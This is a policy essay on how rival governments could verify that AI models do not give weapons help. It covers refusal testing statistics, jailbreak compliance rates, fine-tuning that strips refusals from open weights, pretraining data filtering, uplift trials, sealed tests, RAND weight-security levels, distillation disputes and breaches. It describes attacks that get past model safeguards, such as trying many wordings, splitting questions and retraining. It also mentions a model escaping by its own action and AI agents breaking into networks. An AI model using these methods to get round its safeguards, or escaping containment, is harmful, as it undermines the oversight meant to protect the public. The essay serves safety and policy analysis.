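Inspectors can watch the chips used for copying and training, but help with a weapon may be only a few paragraphs of text that look like any other answer leaving a data centre. The promise to keep such help from terrorists therefore has to rest on models lacking the knowledge or refusing to share it.

Capability absence means that a model cannot give a certain kind of help, even when someone alters or pressures it. Behavioural refusal means that the model could help but declines. An ordinary user gets no help in either case, but a model that refuses might still help if someone alters or pressures it.

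### How developers make a model refuse

Developers first train a model to decline dangerous requests by rewarding refusals. They then add filters, usually smaller models that read requests and answers and block forbidden subjects. Finally, they check accounts to decide who may use a version with fewer blocks.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but anyone can use Fable, while biomedical organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June, queries on some risky topics went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. OpenAI also offers a life sciences model to eligible laboratories, according to its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

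A company that runs its own model can also watch how people use it over time and close accounts. Anthropic blocked scientists this way over possible weapons work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

Filters also block legitimate work. In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic still barred "dual-use" work, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

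The following month, two researchers asked several models a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered, and a molecular biologist scored their best answers at 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the older Claude Opus 5. One question marked by one person is weak evidence of the models' general ability, but a researcher or a terrorist refused by one model can easily try another.

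### What ten thousand refusals prove

Suppose inspectors send 10,000 randomly chosen requests for weapons help to a rival's chatbot, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspectors can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by:

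(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 tests, this upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. The chatbot's true failure rate may be far lower, but these tests cannot show it. At the upper bound, a billion such requests would produce about 300,000 harmful answers. The inspectors would need about three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a billion.

Even this bound holds only if future requests resemble the test requests. Suppose the inspectors had instead sampled everything people ask the chatbot, and one request in 100,000 concerned weapons. Their sample would have had a 90 per cent chance of containing no weapons requests.

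Deliberate attackers weaken the bound further, because they look for the requests most likely to work. If each new wording had an independent 3 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who tried 2,300 wordings would have an even chance of getting an answer. A simple program could send that many in an afternoon. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it and share it, so the failure rate for that wording may be close to 100 per cent. Attackers can also split a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless.

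A government test of a Chinese model shows how much the wording of a request matters. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around refusals. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so the figures do not measure weapons help in particular. Chinese officials might doubt an American agency's verdict on a Chinese competitor, but they could repeat the test because anyone can download the model.

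### What happens when the weights are public

The company that runs a chatbot can repair a filter or close an account after a failure, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without filters or account checks and can train away its tendency to refuse.

OpenAI tried this itself before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra round of training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and material prepared by experts. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

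On one test that required long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. An inspector who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

On other tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the retrained model remained worse than experts. Overall it was weaker at biology than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. A model at the "High" level would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the retrained model fell short of "High". They also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests.

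Those rivals included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues did not give them the same hostile training, so the comparison probably makes the Chinese models look safer than they were.

OpenAI therefore judged gpt-oss safe to release based on its limited capabilities, because its refusals offered almost no protection. The same argument would not work for the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but is not certain. If a developer published the weights of such a model, its refusals would soon provide no protection.

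### Models that never learned

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to aim for a model that cannot help with weapons. The simplest way is to leave dangerous material out of the training text.

The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the main training text. They then tested the models on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing a list of options. They did as well as an unfiltered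 model on subjects outside biology.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, where each step slightly adjusts the model's weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

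That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think this text may be the real obstacle, because the harmless stand-in material and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

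Maiwald and colleagues found much the same for specialised models that predict how proteins behave. Leaving virus proteins out of the training data made the models worse at virus work and hardly affected their other work. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model, which had three billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect larger models better.

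Developers can also suppress knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, once every 50 training steps, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of that text. With a model of about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore it to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage over filtering grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in this one. But training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so at the rate used earlier for H100s, one chip could process the 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute.

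A search tool can defeat a filter without any retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Another safeguard helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that if a search tool can find dangerous text, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. That argument is less reassuring for a capable agent, which could gather and explain hundreds of papers that a novice would not understand.

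Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the models lost some biology along with medicine, though far less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But a broad filter will remove more of the science that doctors and drug companies need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to hide individual words and phrases from the model instead of discarding whole documents.

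Lightly filtering training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as a similar model trained without this filtering. A government's claim that its developers filter their data could therefore be true even if their models remain dangerous. An agreement would have to specify what a model can do after an attack of a stated cost.

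### How much help breaks the promise

Any model that teaches chemistry gives a would-be poisoner some help, so it can neither refuse all such help nor be entirely unable to give it. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. Recent studies of uplift disagree, partly because some measure answers on a screen and others measure laboratory work.

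AI models can help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants were about four times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone. Experts had answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. Of the participants, 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

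In the laboratory, the effect of AI help was hard to detect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with AI models whose safety filters were switched off. The tasks were a harmless version of the work needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

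So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also got further through almost every stage.

Some biologists took the trial as evidence that novices lack the hands-on skill and judgement that no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's records in November 2026 for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. Of the 60 people with AI who got that far, 27 used the wrong materials and four used the wrong method, often on a model's advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 succeeded.

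That is a success rate of 41 per cent for the hands-on step, much higher than the original results suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though nobody can tell how many of the 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because its simplest forms need only basic laboratory skills.

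Two governments could disagree about whether 1.4 times is too much, so they would need to set a threshold in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) proposed one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 participants with limited training to write plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

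Under the main rule, a model gives "material uplift" if, for both new and revised plans, it raises any of the scores by at least a tenth of the scale and the increase is unlikely to be chance. Only the radiological plans met this standard. But the experts rated the model's instructions at least as good as an expert teacher's in 19 to 69 per cent of plans, depending on the type of weapon, so good instructions alone did not always produce much better plans.

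Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model passed a second round of tests. Both changes seem to have worked mainly by making the service more likely to refuse, so the second round is weak evidence about what someone could do with the model's weights.

The framework is much more precise than a promise to give "no real assistance", but its threshold could allow a serious increase in danger. A tenth of a scale from 0 to 100 per cent is 10 percentage points, so a model that raised a plan's chance of success from 3 to 12 per cent would quadruple it and still fall below the threshold. For rare disasters, an agreement should probably limit the ratio between the two chances as well as the difference.

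The standard of comparison matters too. Amazon compared its model with ordinary web search, whereas OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models already in circulation. If each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, small increases could add up to a large one without any release breaking the rule. The two governments could prevent this by comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date.

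### Questions that reveal what the testers know

The best test of a model's knowledge of weapons would cover the steps that hold real attackers back. But a list of those steps is valuable to an attacker, and the answer key is even more so. A rival would also learn from the questions which methods the testers' government considers practical, and perhaps what that government's laboratories have discovered.

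Researchers already withhold such material. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text their filter removed, as a precaution, and OpenAI did not release the version of gpt-oss it had trained to be harmful. In 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that distinguishes worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power. The US government can share such a list with an American company under its own security rules, but it would be very unlikely to send one to China.

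Testing through a customer account would give the questions away, because the company that runs the chatbot can read everything the testers type. If the testers instead used public questions about harmless stand-in facts, a developer could train its model to do badly on those questions. Public tests can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on one widely used set of four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

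Testing is easier when a model's weights are open. American experts can download a Chinese model, retrain it on secret material, and ask it anything without anyone in China learning what they asked. If the model fails, they can tell Beijing that it is dangerous but cannot prove it without showing the questions and answers. They also cannot begin this testing until the weights are released, when everyone else can download the model too.

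### Sealed tests

The two sides could test an unpublished model on the kind of secure cluster described earlier. The cluster would release a single "pass" or "fail", and the two sides would then wipe its machines.

A single result reveals very little, but separate results for 200 named topics would show the owner which topics the testers thought worth asking about. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand how many results to release.

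Because the owner could not see the questions, it would also worry that a hostile government might rig the test so that every rival model failed. The owner could therefore mix its model with several others whose abilities both sides already knew. If the test failed a model known to lack weapons knowledge, or passed one known to be dangerous, neither side would have to accept the other results.

Retraining is harder to fit into a sealed test. The testers would have to retrain the model on dangerous material and test it again, because it might have learned to hide dangerous knowledge and because the promise that such knowledge is absent also covers altered models. In effect, they would be using their own secret text to build a weapons adviser inside a rival's country. Both governments would need great confidence that wiping the machines left nothing behind. If the developer never intends to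 publish the model, the governments might reasonably skip retraining and test only the service as the public uses it.

An agreement could therefore ask for refusal from services and absence from published weights:

> Each party shall ensure that companies offering a covered model to the public block requests for material help with mass-casualty weapons and verify the identity of anyone who receives a version with fewer blocks.

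> Each party shall ensure that its developers publish the weights of a covered model only if agreed tests find no material uplift after retraining that costs up to $1 million.

Rivals could confirm parts of the clause on services without asking sensitive questions. They could verify that filters and identity checks exist, try the harmless stand-in questions, and see how quickly a company responds to a reported jailbreak. These tests would expose a negligent company, but they would not show how well the service resists a determined attacker.

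The clause on published weights would protect people better but impose a greater burden. It would have let OpenAI release gpt-oss, whose worst-case tests assumed a budget of about that size. With present methods, it would probably stop a developer from publishing a model as capable as Mythos, because known filters cost so little to undo. As with other limits on publication, Beijing would probably think most of the burden fell on China.

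### The version a state keeps for itself

A government could keep an unrestricted model under either clause. Both governments would insist on being allowed to, because scientists who develop vaccines or detect attacks need answers that the public should not have.

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, but future developers may be able to make versions that also differ in knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of a model, which the developer can later remove. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this kind of training could produce one version with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. So far the method has removed Spanish, or biology learned from Wikipedia, from models with at most 254 million weights. The researchers expect that users could defeat the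 method, like filtering, by supplying the missing text in a request.

Each government would choose its own trusted users, and the other government might suspect some of them of weapons work. The promise would not resolve that suspicion, because it covers only help that reaches people outside the state.

A terrorist who obtained the weights of an unrestricted model would not need to jailbreak or retrain it, so each government has some reason to care how well the other guards such weights.

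## Whether rivals want each other's models to be secure from theft

If terrorists stole an unrestricted American model, they could use it against China as easily as against the United States. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to want American developers to guard their model weights well. But Chinese spies may want to steal the same model, and strong security would keep them out too. American officials face the same conflict over Chinese developers' security.

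### What a rival's locks are worth

Consider how one government would rate the security of a rival's best unpublished model. Let c be the harm it expects if criminals and terrorists can steal the model, and d the harm it expects if other governments can. Let e be what it expects to gain from being able to steal or sabotage the model itself. Its payoff is then:

| | Governments can break in | Governments cannot break in |
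|---|---|---|
| Criminals can break in | e − c − d | does not arise |
| Criminals cannot break in | e − d | 0 |

Defences that keep out a government's hackers also keep out criminals, so the top-right case does not arise. Defences against criminals are worth c to a government, however much it hopes to gain from its own spying. Defences that also stop governments are worth a further d − e, which is positive only if the government fears thefts by other states more than it values its own thefts.

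Suppose c is 40, d is 10 and e is 30. The payoff is −20 if anyone can break in, 20 if only governments can, and 0 if nobody can. This government would most like its rival's security to stop criminals but not governments, but it would still prefer security that stops everyone to security that stops no one.

In practice, security measures that stop criminals also hinder spies. If they cut e, the gain from spying, from 30 to 20, the payoff with criminals shut out falls from 20 to 10, which is still much better than the −20 when criminals can steal models. Rivals therefore still share an interest in stopping criminals, unless the measures reduce a government's gain from spying by more than they reduce the harm it suffers from criminals.

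How much a state would gain from stealing a rival's model depends on who is ahead. A trailing state could catch up by stealing the leader's model. The leader would gain less from theft, though it might still want to sabotage a project that was overtaking its own. Rivals are therefore unlikely to share an interest in securing models against governments. They are more likely to share an interest in securing them against criminals, but that matters only for models that developers keep secret, and Chinese developers publish many of their best models.

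### Five levels of security

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND sort defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
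|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
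| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a major power that made theft a top priority.

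Moving from SL3 to SL4 roughly means defending against governments as well as criminals. Eight of the 38 methods were probably available only to states, so a developer could in principle keep out criminals and still be vulnerable to a rival's spies.

The leading American developers seem to be near that point. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts them at roughly SL3. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

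Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but in its own August risk report, Anthropic described state attackers who use previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no leading developer could stop them.

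*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level, SL5, and plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would have to disconnect the network that holds the weights from the outside world and have staff carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The goal is to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

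Companies probably can't protect their models from theft on their own. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from theft or sabotage came first, and better sharing of threat and incident reports came second. The paper discloses that three of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing, but neither priority depends much on buying its services.

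### Locks that stop criminals but not spies

A government that wanted its rival to stay at SL3 would be betting that criminals will remain much weaker than states, but AI is narrowing that gap. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A gang with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened simulated network for about $50, might do what once took an intelligence agency, and developers would then need something like SL4 just to stop criminals.

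Secret methods of breaking into computers can also spread to others. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. If American spies relied on a flaw in a Chinese developer's defences, criminals might find the same flaw or steal the tools for exploiting it.

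A state that steals a model also has to guard it. Suppose every holder of a copy has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it to criminals. If three governments steal copies from a single holder, the yearly chance that criminals get the model rises from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent.

A model may also try to escape by its own action, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the defences against this overlap substantially with those against state hackers. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows a spy and an escaping model equally. A government that wants its rival's systems confined therefore has a reason to accept locks that keep out its own spies. In the table, state-proof locks would gain a value, x, for the escapes they prevent, and the government would want them whenever d + x is greater than e.

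### Copying a model through its answers

Most of the American complaints against Chinese companies are about distillation, which does not involve taking the weights. A developer asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that its model gains some of the same abilities. Isolating the weights does not prevent this, because the copier uses the same public service as any customer. Developers also routinely distil their own models.

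In early 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic said DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts might have looked like ordinary customers.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation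 that crossed "the line into IP theft" (quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). His wording implies that some distillation is not IP theft.

According to Xiao's summary, China's commerce ministry replied that such proposals showed double standards and "AI hegemonism". A commentary published by Fudan University argues that the memo turned a technical dispute into policy because Americans were uneasy about China's progress, especially its open models. Neither reply settles whether the copying happened.

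The most detailed accusation is in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published in September. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from American models. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed the companies.

Some of the agencies' dates conflict. They say DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. R1 also came out in January 2025, months before the alleged copying ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but outsiders would need to see the records before relying on these details.

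The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected copiers, which could interfere with safety checks. Chinese evaluators who tested an American model through customer accounts would send thousands of unusual questions, much as copiers do, and might unknowingly receive altered answers.

### Break-ins, a charge and a warning

Several confirmed break-ins show weak security at American developers, though none is known to have led to the theft of a model's weights. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. The group could use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. In September, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used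 to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights or source code. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for outside testers.

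An OpenAI engineer whom police arrested on 9 October is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room and has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden recorder could still capture something valuable, because a brief conversation can reveal a useful training method (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

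The public record is a poor guide to what governments have stolen. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

China has also made accusations. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. "Backdoor" suggests that the opening was deliberate, which is a more serious accusation than reporting an ordinary flaw. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

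American restrictions may make theft more tempting. No Chinese organisation was among those that received Mythos to strengthen their defences. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to key models on national security grounds (Wallis, 2026, *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*). A government that fears a model and cannot obtain it legally has more to gain by stealing it, so e rises. Washington may still be right to restrict such models, but it should expect more attempts to steal them.

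### Whether spying steadies the rivalry

Mutual spying could calm both governments. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Likewise, if a government could see that its rival's secret model was only slightly better than its own, it would have less reason to rush or attack. Deterrence by sabotage also needs spies who can detect a dangerous project early.

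Spying on a rival's AI models carries a risk that photographing its missiles does not, because a spy who can read a laboratory's research computers may also be able to copy the model. Watching a rival can therefore spread the models that worry both sides. The victim also cannot easily tell whether a spy came to look or to sabotage. Tampering with the training might make the model harder to control, which could hurt both countries.

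Fear of theft also discourages inspections. A laboratory that has just lost secrets to a rival's spies is unlikely to let that rival's engineers inspect it, even if it has kept every promise. This is another example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since each theft reduces how open a state can safely be.

Better security at AI laboratories would not remove the problem, because it would also cut off some of the evidence that intelligence agencies now gather about a rival's compliance. If both countries reached SL5, each would depend more on agreed checks, such as sealed test clusters and meters on power and network cables. The case for spying is therefore strongest for methods that reveal progress without giving access to the model, such as tracking chip purchases and electricity use, which do not require weak security at the rival's laboratories.

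### Deals that leave spying alone

A mutual promise not to steal weights would be hard to enforce. The 2015 cyber deal forbade theft for commercial advantage, and an intelligence agency could always say that it took a model for national defence. An agreement could instead address thieves whom neither government wants to succeed:

> Each party shall require its developers to protect the unpublished weights of covered models from theft by criminal groups and employees, and to have an independent auditor test this protection every year.

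This would add to what companies already promise. Of the voluntary policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 11 cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds. But a company pays the full cost of its security and would bear only part of the harm from a theft, so it will tend to spend too little. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

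The rule does badly on observable compliance and tolerable disclosure because an audit report could also help a rival break in. The governments could exchange their standards and audit dates, but neither would show the other the results. Each would have to rely on the other's self-interest in protecting its models, which is fairly strong because the owner of a stolen model loses its investment as well as its safety.

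The second kind of deal would require a warning after a theft:

> If a party learns that a non-state group has obtained the unpublished weights of a covered model, it shall notify the other party within 72 hours, naming the model and the harm it could do.

The warning would give the other government time to repair vulnerable networks and search rented servers for the stolen copy. A government could send it through the September incident channel without explaining how the thieves got in. But the rival's spies would learn from the warning that a copy was in circulation, and they might try to buy it. A government would probably accept that risk if it expected an attack soon, and stay silent if it thought it could recover the copy first.

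Some defensive methods are already shared, since RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard are public and Chinese developers can use them. Xiao also proposes a way for rivals to notify each other of vulnerabilities in AI systems. Both governments have reasons to hold back, because they can use unknown flaws for spying. American officials have an established process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that state hackers benefit. The easiest flaws to share would be those that criminals are already exploiting in software both countries use, because those flaws have lost most of their value as secrets.
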